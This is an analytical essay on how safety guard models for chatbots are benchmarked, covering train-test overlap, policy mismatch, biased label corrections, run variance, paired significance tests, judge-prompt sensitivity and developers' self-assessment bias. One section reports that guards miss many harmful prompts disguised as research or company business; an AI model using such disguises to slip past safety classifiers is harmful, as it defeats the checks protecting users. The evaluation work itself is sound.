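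Dehghani and colleagues discuss several alternatives, including averaging a tool's ranks on the separate tasks. This keeps a large gap on one set from dominating, but it counts a lead of 0.1 points as much as a lead of ten. GuardReasoner scores higher on three sets, WildGuard on two, and they tie on SimpleSafetyTests. A claim that one guard is better overall is fairly weak if it depends on the choice of average. GuardReasoner's lead on responses depends less on that choice, falling only from 3.3 points to 2.1 in a plain average.

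### Training on the same sources

In the table, GuardReasoner leads WildGuard on ToxicChat, WildGuardTest and Aegis. Liu and colleagues trained it on the training portions of those three collections, plus BeaverTails, and the three test sets make up 71% of the weighted prompt average. On the other three sets, GuardReasoner ties with WildGuard or trails it.

Training and testing a guard on separate portions of one data set is fair, because the portions contain different examples. But those examples share a source, a style and a labelling policy, so the guard can learn features specific to the data set as well as signs of harm. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures this effect with linear probes that detect malicious prompts from the activations of four language models. The probes were fitted to 18 data sets. Ordinary cross-validation took the test examples from the same data sets as the training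 examples, while a stricter test held out one whole data set at a time.

AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks attacks above harmless prompts, was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on the ordinary test. On individual data sets, the gap in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 points. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's data set with 96.6% accuracy. When a data set contains mostly attacks or mostly harmless prompts, a classifier can often label a prompt correctly by recognising which data set it came from.

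The effect on GuardReasoner seems smaller. Liu and colleagues tested it with four amounts of training data, and the three smaller amounts match the full collection with one source removed at a time. The figures below are the largest model's weighted prompt averages after the first stage of training.

| Training data | Average F1 on prompts |
|---|---|
| All four sources | 80.35 |
| Without ToxicChat | 80.13 |
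| Without Aegis | 80.21 |
| Without BeaverTails | 77.83 |

Removing the ToxicChat data lowered the average score by only 0.22 points. If the whole loss was on ToxicChat, the score there fell by about half a point, so related training data would explain very little of the eight-point lead over WildGuard. The paper reports only averages, so gains elsewhere might hide a larger loss on ToxicChat. Still, this result is better evidence than the pattern of leads, and it suggests that most of GuardReasoner's advantage on ToxicChat has another cause.

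### A test on 145 new prompts

Prompts that no developer has seen would avoid the problem. Young tested guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. It also had the largest drop, 57.2 points, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

Accuracy exaggerates some of the drops because the two groups contain different proportions of harmful prompts. Young's counts by category imply 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in the public group, but 135 harmful and 10 harmless in the new one. A guard that flagged everything would score 62% on the public group and 93% on the new one, far above every guard in the study. The last two columns below show the estimated share of harmful prompts that each guard caught, with ranges that cover every possible result on the ten harmless prompts.

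| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0 | 33.8 | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 87.1 | 41.5 | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8 | 46.9 | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 60.9 | 51.0 | about 59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2 | 49.7 | about 50% | 46–53% |
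| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1 | 24.8 | about 22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard dropped in both accuracy and the share of harmful prompts it caught. The larger Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy but caught roughly the same share of harmful prompts in both groups. It lets almost every prompt through, which raised its accuracy a lot on the public prompts, 500 of which were harmless, but very little on the new ones.

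The two guards with the smallest drops in accuracy were Granite Guardian 3.2 and the smaller Llama Guard 3. Young recommends treating the ability to generalise as the main measure of a guard, and suggests that these two may be better choices against new attacks. However, both wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts, so a customer would have to accept many false alarms.

Young puts the margin of error for 145 prompts at 8.2 points, so chance cannot explain a 57-point drop. But chance could easily explain the guards' ranking on the new prompts, where WildGuard leads Qwen3Guard by about 11 prompts.

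That margin also assumes the new prompts are a random sample of the attacks a guard might face. Young wrote them in a few styles, and 75 of the 135 harmful ones present a request as either research or company business. A guard that misses a harmful request framed in one of these ways may miss dozens of similar ones. The sample is therefore closer to eight styles than to 135 independent prompts as evidence of how guards handle new attacks in general. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that seemed likely to succeed.

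Some of the labels are also debatable. One new prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many policies would allow. The study reports good agreement between annotators, but annotators following one policy can agree on a label that is wrong under a guard's own policy.

The cause of the drop is unclear. Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on some of the public prompts, or on many similar ones, or the new prompts may be harder. Young says the experiment cannot prove contamination. A third group of prompts, newly written in the style of the public ones, would help to separate these explanations. A guard should do badly on that group if it had memorised public prompts, but well if it struggled only with professional disguises.

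### When policies disagree

A guard can follow its own policy perfectly and still get a mediocre score. Suppose the policy behind a test set makes 200 of 1,000 prompts harmful, and a guard's stricter policy makes those 200 and another 100 harmful. The guard's recall is 100%, but its precision is 66.7% and its F1 is 80. In general, a guard that applies its own policy without a single mistake scores

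F1 = 2 × (prompts harmful under both policies) / (harmful under the test's policy + harmful under the guard's policy)

A less accurate guard that followed the test's policy could score 85 and appear to be better.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes WildGuard as a good fit for Aegis but too strict for OpenAI Moderation. It also notes that policies disagree more about prompts than about responses. Some developers let a borderline prompt through because the chatbot may answer it safely, while others prefer to block it.

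The scores of the largest Qwen3Guard support this. Switching between strict and loose mode changes its F1 by an average of 7.5 points on the seven English prompt sets, but only 1.8 on the seven response sets. Comparisons on responses should therefore be less sensitive to policy, except on SafeRLHF, where the modes differ by 6.3 points.

Policies can also cover different subjects. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which is a data set and not the similarly named PolyGuard model, takes its labels from the written policies of companies and regulators. Under Instagram's rules, the guards in its tests averaged an F1 of 0.715 on hate speech but 0.273 on identity misrepresentation. An author could raise or lower every guard's overall score by changing the proportions of these two categories, and a larger share of misrepresentation examples would favor guards whose developers had included that category.

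Researchers who combine data sets often try to translate labels from one policy to another, for example by mapping two categories called "violence" onto each other. This fails when the definitions differ, or when a set has only safe and unsafe labels. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merges parts of nine data sets and reports that direct mapping introduced "mismatch and noise". The researchers instead had three language models from different companies relabel each example under one policy with 15 categories. They accepted 20,133 labels on which all three models agreed, and sent the disputed cases to human annotators. This makes the labels consistent, but a guard whose policy is similar to the shared one will still have an advantage, and all three models can make the same mistake.

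### Correcting labels where a guard disagrees

Some labels are wrong, and correcting them can change a close ranking. Dehghani and colleagues cite an earlier study that found errors in 6% of the labels in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection. But the way researchers look for errors can favour one tool.

Liu and colleagues sampled cases where GuardReasoner's verdict differed from the label. They had three people relabel these cases while looking at GuardReasoner's verdict and explanation, and then recalculated the scores.

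| Guard | All prompt sets, original labels | All prompt sets, corrected | OpenAI Moderation, original labels | OpenAI Moderation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 81.09 | 89.92 | 72.00 | 83.36 |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning | 78.00 | 81.28 | 76.78 | 77.78 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 68.47 | 69.37 | 79.69 | 77.66 |

GuardReasoner gains almost nine points, while Llama Guard 3 gains less than one. On OpenAI Moderation, Llama Guard 3 goes from leading GuardReasoner by 7.7 points to trailing it by 5.7.

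The procedure makes a result like this likely even if every correction is right. The annotators looked only at GuardReasoner's apparent errors, so each changed label turned an error into a correct answer. Where Llama Guard 3 had agreed with the old label, the same change turned its correct answer into an error. Nobody searched for cases where Llama Guard 3 was right and the label was wrong. Liu and colleagues keep the original labels in their main comparison and use the experiment to argue that GuardReasoner's explanations help people find bad labels. But the gain in GuardReasoner's score is poor evidence even for that claim, since it would also appear if the explanations had persuaded the annotators to accept wrong verdicts.

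*CourtGuard* (2026) describes a similar audit with a stricter rule for changing labels. Its researchers examined cases that their own system had flagged despite a harmless label, and changed a label only if three people all agreed with the system's reasoning. They report changing 14.67% of labels for BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat. The unanimity rule protects against careless changes, but the audit still leaves out labels the system agreed with and harmful labels on cases it didn't flag.

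A fairer audit would draw examples at random or include disagreements from every guard in the comparison. It would also hide the guards' outputs from the annotators and give them the test set's written policy. Without that policy, annotators may replace a label that was correct under it with one that follows a different policy.

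## Random variation and the choice of judge

A lead of a few points can arise by chance. A guard may give different answers when researchers run it again, and another sample of test prompts would produce different scores. When a language model judges the outputs, a different judge might rank the tools differently.

### Variation between runs

Hoover and colleagues ran each model in the DynaGuard paper two to six times per test set. The table shows the average F1 for six of the models, with the standard deviation over the runs in brackets.

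| Model | HarmBench responses | WildGuardTest responses | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard (8B) | 87.0 (0.5) | 80.8 (0.1) | 73.1 (0.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.6 (0.4) | 75.4 (0.5) | 70.1 (1.2) |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 85.6 (0.5) | 78.4 (0.6) | 22.0 (1.8) |
| WildGuard | 86.0 (0.6) | 74.2 (0.4) | 20.9 (18.6) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.2 (0.5) | 69.9 (1.4) | 13.1 (5.7) |
| ShieldGemma | 44.1 (8.8) | 41.6 (5.9) | 38.2 (11.9) |

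The paper tests ten models on seven test sets, and the standard deviation is below one point in 43 of the 70 combinations. ShieldGemma's standard deviation ranges from 5.3 to 11.9. WildGuard's scores vary little on the ordinary safety sets, but on DynaBench their standard deviation is almost as large as their average.

A single run of ShieldGemma would therefore be a weak basis for comparison. Suppose its HarmBench scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and a new guard always scores exactly ShieldGemma's average. The new guard would lead by five points or more in 28% of single ShieldGemma runs. Averaging six runs cuts the standard deviation to 8.8 / √6 = 3.6 points, still larger than many published leads. This random variation can hurt the new tool as easily as help it, unlike the luck that comes from trying many configurations.

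Sampling settings are one source of variation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Lowering the temperature setting makes likely words even more likely. Hoover and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for models without documented settings. At 0.6, a guard that gives "Yes" a probability of 60% prints it in about 66% of runs and "No" in the rest, while a guard that gives "Yes" a probability of 99% prints it in practically every run. Results therefore vary more between runs for guards with many borderline verdicts.

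Ordinary sampling can't fully explain ShieldGemma's numbers, though, because independent random verdicts mostly cancel out over a large test set. Even if a guard's verdicts on the 602 HarmBench responses were all coin tosses, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of only 50 / √602 = 2.0 points. F1 can vary somewhat more than accuracy, but probably not four times as much. Something must have shifted many verdicts in the same direction within a run. The cause is unknown, but the software may have restarted from the same random seed for every example, so that all the borderline verdicts got the same draw. This would have the same effect as moving the threshold between runs.

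Researchers can avoid sampling by reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly, as *ShieldGemma* recommends. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a paper about memory in AI agents, reports that when Gemma and Llama models scored the same items twice, the log-odds of the verdict typically changed by about 0.00000001. They changed by 0.2 to 0.5 with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. ShieldGemma is built on Gemma 2, so reading its probabilities directly should remove nearly all of its variation between runs.

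### Variation between test sets

Repeated runs on the same examples measure only part of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates it into two parts:

total variance = prediction variance + data variance

Prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data variance comes from the choice of questions, and it remains even if the model always answers a given question the same way. In Wang's example, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52 correctly. A different set of 100 such questions could easily reverse the order, since each score has a standard deviation of about five.

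Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found a rule of thumb for many tests. The standard error of the difference between two models is roughly

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions)

DynaBench has 543 conversations, so at an accuracy of about 72% the standard error is 1.9 points and the 95% margin is 3.8. The largest DynaGuard leads GPT-4o-mini there by 3.0 points. Variation between runs alone would give a standard error of 0.5 points, which would put the lead beyond doubt. When the choice of conversations is included, the lead is about as small as this test set can detect. This estimate is rough because the standard error formula is for accuracy rather than F1, and averaging six runs narrows the margin somewhat.

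### Testing a difference on the same examples

Two guards usually classify the same examples, so researchers can compare them example by example. In this invented case, guards A and B each label 1,000 prompts.

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 800 | 60 |
| A wrong | 35 | 105 |

A is right on 86.0% of the prompts and B on 83.5%. McNemar's test uses only the 95 prompts on which one guard is right and the other wrong, because the other 905 don't help to show which is better. A is right on 60 of the 95 and B on 35. If the guards were equally accurate, either would be equally likely to be right on each of these prompts, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for A's lead.

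To calculate an interval, give each prompt a score of 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.025, the lead of 2.5 points. Its standard error is

√((0.095 − 0.025²) / 1,000) = 0.0097

where 0.095 is the share of prompts on which only one guard is right. The 95% interval is 2.5 ± 1.9 points, or 0.6 to 4.4.

Many papers instead give each tool its own interval, and readers check whether the intervals overlap. Here A's interval (83.8 to 88.2) and B's (81.2 to 85.8) overlap by two points, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the lead could be due to chance.

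Checking for overlap is too strict for two reasons. First, it adds the two margins of error together, even though A's score is unlikely to be too high and B's too low by the full margin at once. For independent samples, the margin for a difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, so with equal margins, the overlap check requires a lead 41% larger than necessary. Second, it doesn't account for the guards having seen the same prompts. An unusually hard set lowers both scores and affects the difference much less. In the example, treating the two samples as independent would give an interval of −0.6 to 5.6, which includes zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" and recommends reporting the standard error of each difference.

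F1 is not an average over examples, so it needs a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate both guards' F1 on this sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the differences.
4. Cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

If the test set contains groups of similar prompts, the draw should take whole groups.

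*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for guards that check the actions of computer-using agents, includes paired intervals of this kind. Gemini 3 Pro Preview clearly beat GPT 5.1, by 16.6 ± 5.9 points of accuracy. GPT 5.1 scored 3.1 ± 6.2 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the test does not establish which of those two is better. Three of the six intervals in the comparison include zero.

Two guards can behave differently even when a test shows no significant difference in their accuracy. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared its own Mamba classifier with PromptGuard on one data set and found no significant difference in accuracy (McNemar's test, p = 0.076). But PromptGuard flagged all 100 harmless samples in that set, while Mamba passed 58 of them.

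These tests normally require each tool's verdict on each example, which papers rarely report, but totals are sometimes enough. On HarmBench's 239 harmful prompts, WildGuard caught 234 and the largest GuardReasoner caught 203. WildGuard missed only five, so GuardReasoner caught at most five that WildGuard missed. If it caught all five, WildGuard caught 36 that GuardReasoner missed. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 36 to 5 less than once in a million times, and any other split consistent with the totals is even more uneven.

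### Twelve prompts for one judge

Most guard comparisons use fixed labels. In tests of attacks and defences, however, researchers often have to determine whether a chatbot's free-form answer is harmful. They usually leave this to a judge, whose prompt they also have to write.

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) measured how much the judge's prompt matters. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests from HarmBench once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged all the answers with 12 different prompts. With half of the prompts, the judge had to assess each claim in an answer separately, and with the other half it had to give one overall verdict. Within each half, some prompts gave the judge the role of a safety expert and others did not. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four resulting designs. All 12 prompts used the same definition of harm.

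The table shows the percentage of answers that the judge labeled harmful. The last column shows the largest difference between prompts that have the same design and differ only in wording.

| Model tested | Lowest | Highest | Difference | Difference from wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
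| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Small changes to the judge's prompt had large effects on its ratings. The judge rated 31.8% of DeepSeek's answers harmful when the prompt began "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using a structured rubric", but 20.3% when it began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation".

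A stricter judge prompt affects some models more than others, so using the same prompt for every model does not solve the problem. GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek was 10 points with one prompt and 32 with another, although the answers being judged were the same.

The rankings changed less than the scores. Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings from two prompts averaged 0.89, so about one pair of models in 18 changed order, mostly among the middle-ranked models. Zhang repeatedly redrew the 400 requests at random and checked whether any prompts disagreed about which model in a pair was safer. They disagreed about GLM-5 and Claude in 84% of the samples, and about Kimi and Claude in 68%. DeepSeek was reliably last. Zhang also describes MiniMax's first place as stable, but the prompts disagreed about MiniMax and GPT-4.1 in 52% of the samples.

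Most of the instability came from copyright requests. The share of copyright answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 points between judge prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 and harassment did not vary at all. A quarter of the requests concern copyright, so copyright alone can move the overall score by about ten points, and the average score of the six models varied by about 12. Judges may find it hard to decide whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful. A comparison that covers only weapons or cybercrime should depend much less on the judge's prompt.

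The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which prompt is most accurate. It also tests only one judge thoroughly. A supplementary experiment divided the prompts among three judges, and the average rank correlation fell to 0.74. But each judge got different prompts, so the experiment does not separate the effects of judge and wording.

### The smallest lead a judged benchmark can detect

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how large a difference has to be before a judged benchmark can distinguish it from noise. Nine judges rated the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) from 0 to 5, three times each. Anand used the roughly 350,000 ratings to calculate a floor for each benchmark, called the minimum detectable difference:

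floor = 1.96 × √(2σ²)

σ² = A/i + B/j + C/(i × j) + D/(i × j × r)

Here i is the number of questions, j the number of judges and r the number of runs. A measures how much the systems' relative scores vary between questions, and B how much they vary between judges. C measures the variation between combinations of question and judge, and D the variation between runs. Adding questions reduces every term except B/j, so with a single judge the floor never reaches zero.

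With one judge, one run and each benchmark's usual number of questions, the floor was 0.41 points for AlpacaEval 2, 0.54 for MT-Bench and 0.61 for Arena-Hard, three common tests of chatbots. It was 1.24 for a set of questions that Anand assembled. Anand also collected 60 improvements that papers had reported on judged benchmarks and converted them to the same scale. The median was 0.28 points, below all four floors. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were below that benchmark's floor.

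The MT-Bench result is the stronger one, because most of the other 43 improvements came from benchmarks whose floors Anand did not measure. The floors may also be somewhat high, since the nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. The floor is a demanding standard, because it is meant to show whether a lead would probably hold up with a different judge. An improvement below it may still be real, but a single test with one judge cannot establish that. None of these benchmarks is about safety, so the numbers do not carry over directly to safety tools.

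A paired bootstrap does not solve this problem if it redraws only the questions and keeps the same judge. In Anand's data, confidence intervals computed this way were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. Repeated runs can also mislead if they return stored copies of earlier answers. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeats did this, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

Judges agreed far more when asked which of two answers was better, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That effect is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of this type, so researchers need to test both orders.

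### An accurate judge can favour one side

Reporting a judge's overall accuracy does not show that it treats both sides of a comparison equally. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the exact relation:

error in the measured difference = b₁ − b₂

b = (false-alarm rate × share of harmless answers) − (miss rate × share of harmful answers)

Each side has its own b, the amount by which the judge overstates that side's harmful rate. If the two values of b are equal, they cancel out in the difference between the two rates.

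Crayton's own experiment is about made-up facts, not harm. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then received different types of follow-up prompt. An automatic scorer, partly based on a language model, checked whether they made unsupported claims. Its overall F1 was 91.6, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% for one type of prompt to 33.3% for another. Those rates come from only 38 and 21 answers, too few to show that they really differ.

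A second test on 300 matched cases is more convincing. According to the scorer, models made unsupported claims 9.3 points more often after a prompt that expressed confidence in their knowledge than after a neutral one. With reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, and its interval included zero. The reference labels came from another language model, so they may contain errors too, but a second model's labels gave the same 2.3-point difference.

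The same thing could happen in a comparison of two safety tools. Suppose defence A makes a chatbot refuse briefly, while defence B makes it explain the topic safely. Suppose also that the judge catches every harmful answer but sometimes mistakes B's safe explanations for harmful ones.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that really are harmful | 10% | 10% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 2% | 12% |
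| Harmful rate according to the judge | 11.8% | 20.8% |
| Corrected with each defence's own false-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected with the average false-alarm rate, 7% | 5.2% | 14.8% |

The judge is right about 94% of the time overall, yet it gives A a lead of nine points over an equally good rival.

The corrected rates use a formula from 1978 that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt to language-model judges:

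corrected rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of answers the judge labels harmful, q₀ the share of harmless answers it labels correctly, and q₁ the share of harmful answers it labels correctly. For defence B, the formula gives (0.208 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.88 + 1 − 1) = 0.10.

Researchers can estimate q₀ and q₁ by having people label a sample of the answers. The share of harmful answers can differ between the sample and the test, but the judge's error rates must be the same in both. That assumption is doubtful when one sample is used for two tools that produce different kinds of answers. In the last row of the table, correcting both defences' results with the average error rate makes the false lead slightly larger.

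Small samples also make the correction imprecise. With 100 human-labelled harmless answers for each defence, the corrected difference in the example would have a margin of about seven points either way. Crayton corrected another measured difference, of 11.3 points, using error rates estimated from 48 answers per prompt type. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

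If people have to label some answers anyway, it may be better to use their labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculated when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels, assuming that the judge can label unlimited answers for free. If the judge is equally good at recognising harmful and harmless answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time when half the answers are harmful, and about 93% of the time when a tenth are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

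## How often authors' own methods win, and what outside tests find

Each choice authors make in configuring a competitor can move its score by a few points, and sometimes by far more. To measure the combined effect, researchers have counted how often a new method wins in the paper that introduces it, and checked whether it still wins when other people run the test. Most of these counts come from computational biology, where many teams publish software for the same task.

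### Counts from other fields

*The self‐assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 papers whose authors had tested their own methods. None of the papers presented its method as good but not the best. Most papers reporting the best performance used only one or two measures. When papers used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them.

*The self-assessment trap* (2011), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, describes a genomics meeting where every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own method first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. This makes sense, because speakers stood to gain from ranking their own method first but much less from how they ranked the others.

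The pattern also appears among programs that predict whether a change in a protein causes disease. *Interpreting protein variant effects with computational predictors and deep mutational scanning* reviews the papers that introduced 25 of these programs, and in almost every paper the new program came out ahead. Fathmm's developers, for example, ranked it above MutPred and eight other programs, but MutPred did better than Fathmm in later comparisons by other groups.

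Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) measured the size of the effect in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*. They studied methods for cleaning data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. They looked for pairs of methods that were compared both in the paper introducing the newer one and in a later study by people who had developed neither. The later study could introduce a third method, because its authors would have no stake in how the first two ranked. The table shows how often the newer method ranked higher, with ties counted as half.

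| Who ran the comparison | Counting whole papers | Counting separate tests within papers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the newer method | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) |
| People who had developed neither | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

If the newer methods had won as often in their own papers as they did in outsiders' tests, they would have won about 12 of the 19 comparisons instead of 18. They still won more than half of the outsiders' comparisons, so some of the progress was real. The percentages are rough because the person who extracted the data knew which papers introduced which methods, and the comparisons overlap too much for Buchka and colleagues to calculate margins of error.

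Part of such a gap would appear even if every team tested fairly. Suppose 100 teams each develop a method, half of the methods are better than the existing one, and a fair test gives the right verdict 80% of the time. If teams publish only when they win, 50 papers appear, 40 about methods that really are better and 10 about worse methods that got lucky. The new method wins in all 50 papers, but in a second fair test only 32 of the better methods and 2 of the worse ones would win again, which is 68%. These invented numbers produce a gap much like the one in the table, with no badly configured competitors. A drop in later tests is therefore weak evidence of an unfair comparison unless someone also looks for the cause.

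### Looking for the cause

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) examined two pairs of methods from rival teams, one pair for sorting cancer patients into subtypes and one for finding genes whose activity differs between two conditions. They reproduced each team's results, then ran each method on the rival team's data, against that team's competitors and with that team's measures.

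| Method | On its developers' test | On the rival team's test |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus (cancer) | Clearly first | Fourth of eight at best, depending on the measure |
| NEMO (cancer) | First or tied for first on two of four measures | First |
| SFMEB (genes) | Highest median score in 13 of 15 settings | Lowest in 17 of 24 |
| MBCdeg2 (genes) | Strong, with failures in some settings | Lowest in 10 of 15 |

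Nießl and colleagues then changed the data, competitors and measures separately, and found that the data mattered most. This surprised them in the cancer task, because both teams had used the same public collection. The PINSPlus team's test included all ten cancer types from the NEMO team's test, and PINSPlus found significant differences in survival for nine of them. PINSPlus did badly on the NEMO team's versions of the data, probably because the two teams had cleaned the data differently.

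NEMO was the only method that held up. Its developers reused the design of a comparison study they had published earlier, so they could not easily have fitted the test to the new method. One case proves little, but this result is what we would expect if choosing the test design in advance helps.

The experiment also revealed a mistake that only helped competitors. A default setting in the SFMEB team's software had replaced some scores with one minus the correct value, and correcting this increased SFMEB's lead on its own test. Four methods are too few to show how common any of this is. They also came from unusually open teams, since Nießl and colleagues rejected most candidate papers for lack of working public code.

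Weak competitors played a much larger role in fluid physics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. Standard programs solve these equations on a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. McGreivy and Hakim therefore counted a comparison as fair only if it compared the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time and used an efficient standard program.

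Of 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat a standard program, and 60 of those (79%) broke at least one rule. Many compared the speed of a neural network with that of the much more accurate program that produced its training data. A standard program also runs orders of magnitude faster on a coarse grid, so these comparisons don't show that the network is faster at the same accuracy.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard programs, and the standard programs won seven. One claimed 1,000-fold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown, and another shrank to a sevenfold speed-up, which is still useful. The 14 papers that seemed to follow both rules tended to report smaller improvements. These results are better evidence about why methods win than a count of wins is, although McGreivy and Hakim decided for themselves which programs counted as efficient and mostly chose highly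 cited papers to repeat.

### Why authors rarely report a loss

Norel and colleagues point to referees and journals, which require authors to compare their own method with others and so force them to act as "judge, jury and executioner". Buchka and colleagues add that authors who fear rejection may feel pressure to show that their method is superior, and may report the data sets or measures on which it does best.

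Authors also know their own method better than its competitors. Buchka and colleagues write that authors will probably look for a bug if their own method does badly in a test, but may simply accept a competitor's bad result. This can happen without bad intent, and it would explain how a score as implausible as ShieldGemma-2B's 13.9 on OpenAI Moderation can end up in a published table.

Negative results are scarce in McGreivy and Hakim's field. In a random sample of papers on solving such equations with machine learning, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim think well-meaning researchers look for ways machine learning can help and are less interested in reporting where it doesn't. They add that careers and well-paid jobs depend on the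 assumption that it will be useful.

Their other evidence of selective reporting is weaker than it looks. They compared the 76 papers with 60 papers on a technique known to be slower than standard programs. In the first group, 80% of abstracts reported speed or cost, compared with 8% in the second. But a paper could enter the first group only if it compared speed or cost somewhere, and just seven papers in the second group did. Five of those seven (71%) put the comparison in the abstract, which is close to the first group's 80%. It is still striking that so few papers in the second group compared speed or cost, but the first group is not a proper control for that.

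Guard model papers face the same pressures, and many of the teams also want people to adopt their model. Still, some papers, including those introducing GLiGuard, UniGuard and PolicyGuard, print tables in which a rival wins. Such losses are probably easier to report here than in a field where accuracy is the only selling point, because a small or fast guard can be worth publishing even if it is less accurate.

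The percentages from biology and physics depend on each field's habits, so they do not carry over to guards, but the causes probably do. McGreivy and Hakim's rule about equal accuracy closely resembles comparing guards at the same false-alarm rate, and their rule about efficient programs corresponds to including the strongest competitor. Comparing guards is more complicated, though, because two reasonable policies can differ on whether a prompt is harmful, whereas an equation has a correct solution.

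### Guard models in other people's tests

GuardBench (2024), an early outside test, covered 13 models on 40 data sets. Most of those models were versions of Llama Guard or older moderation classifiers, according to *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), so its results are little help in checking newer claims. Harsh and colleagues, who work at the company Domyn, tested 14 open guard models, none of them Domyn's, on 79,331 texts.

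*Poly-Guard*, the data set built from the written policies of companies and regulators, tests 19 guards in eight areas, including finance, law and education. Two team members list an affiliation with Virtue AI, an AI security company, but none of the guards is from that company.

These results are enough to repeat Buchka and colleagues' exercise on a small scale. The table shows leads in F1 points. For *Poly-Guard*, each guard's score is the plain average of the 12 columns in the main results.

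| Comparison | Lead in the developers' paper | Lead in an outside test |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard over the first Llama Guard | 11.7 | 45.7 (*Poly-Guard*) |
| ShieldGemma (9B) over WildGuard | 4.3 | −48.2 (*Poly-Guard*) |
| ShieldGemma (2B) over WildGuard | 4.4 | −14.8 (Harsh and colleagues) |
| GuardReasoner (3B) over WildGuard | 2.8 | −12.9 (Harsh and colleagues) |
| DynaGuard (8B) over WildGuard, ordinary safety | 1.1 | −1.9 (Harsh and colleagues) |
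| Qwen3Guard over WildGuard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 0.4 (8B) | 2.3 (4B, Harsh and colleagues) |
| Qwen3Guard over WildGuard, "controversial" counted as safe | 0.5 (8B) | −12.0 (4B, Harsh and colleagues) |

Outside tests confirm WildGuard's large lead over the first Llama Guard, but not most of the smaller leads. Outside testers also agree with several developers that WildGuard is a strong older model. But six of the seven rows use WildGuard as the older model, so they are not independent, and a test that happened to suit WildGuard would put all its rivals at a disadvantage.

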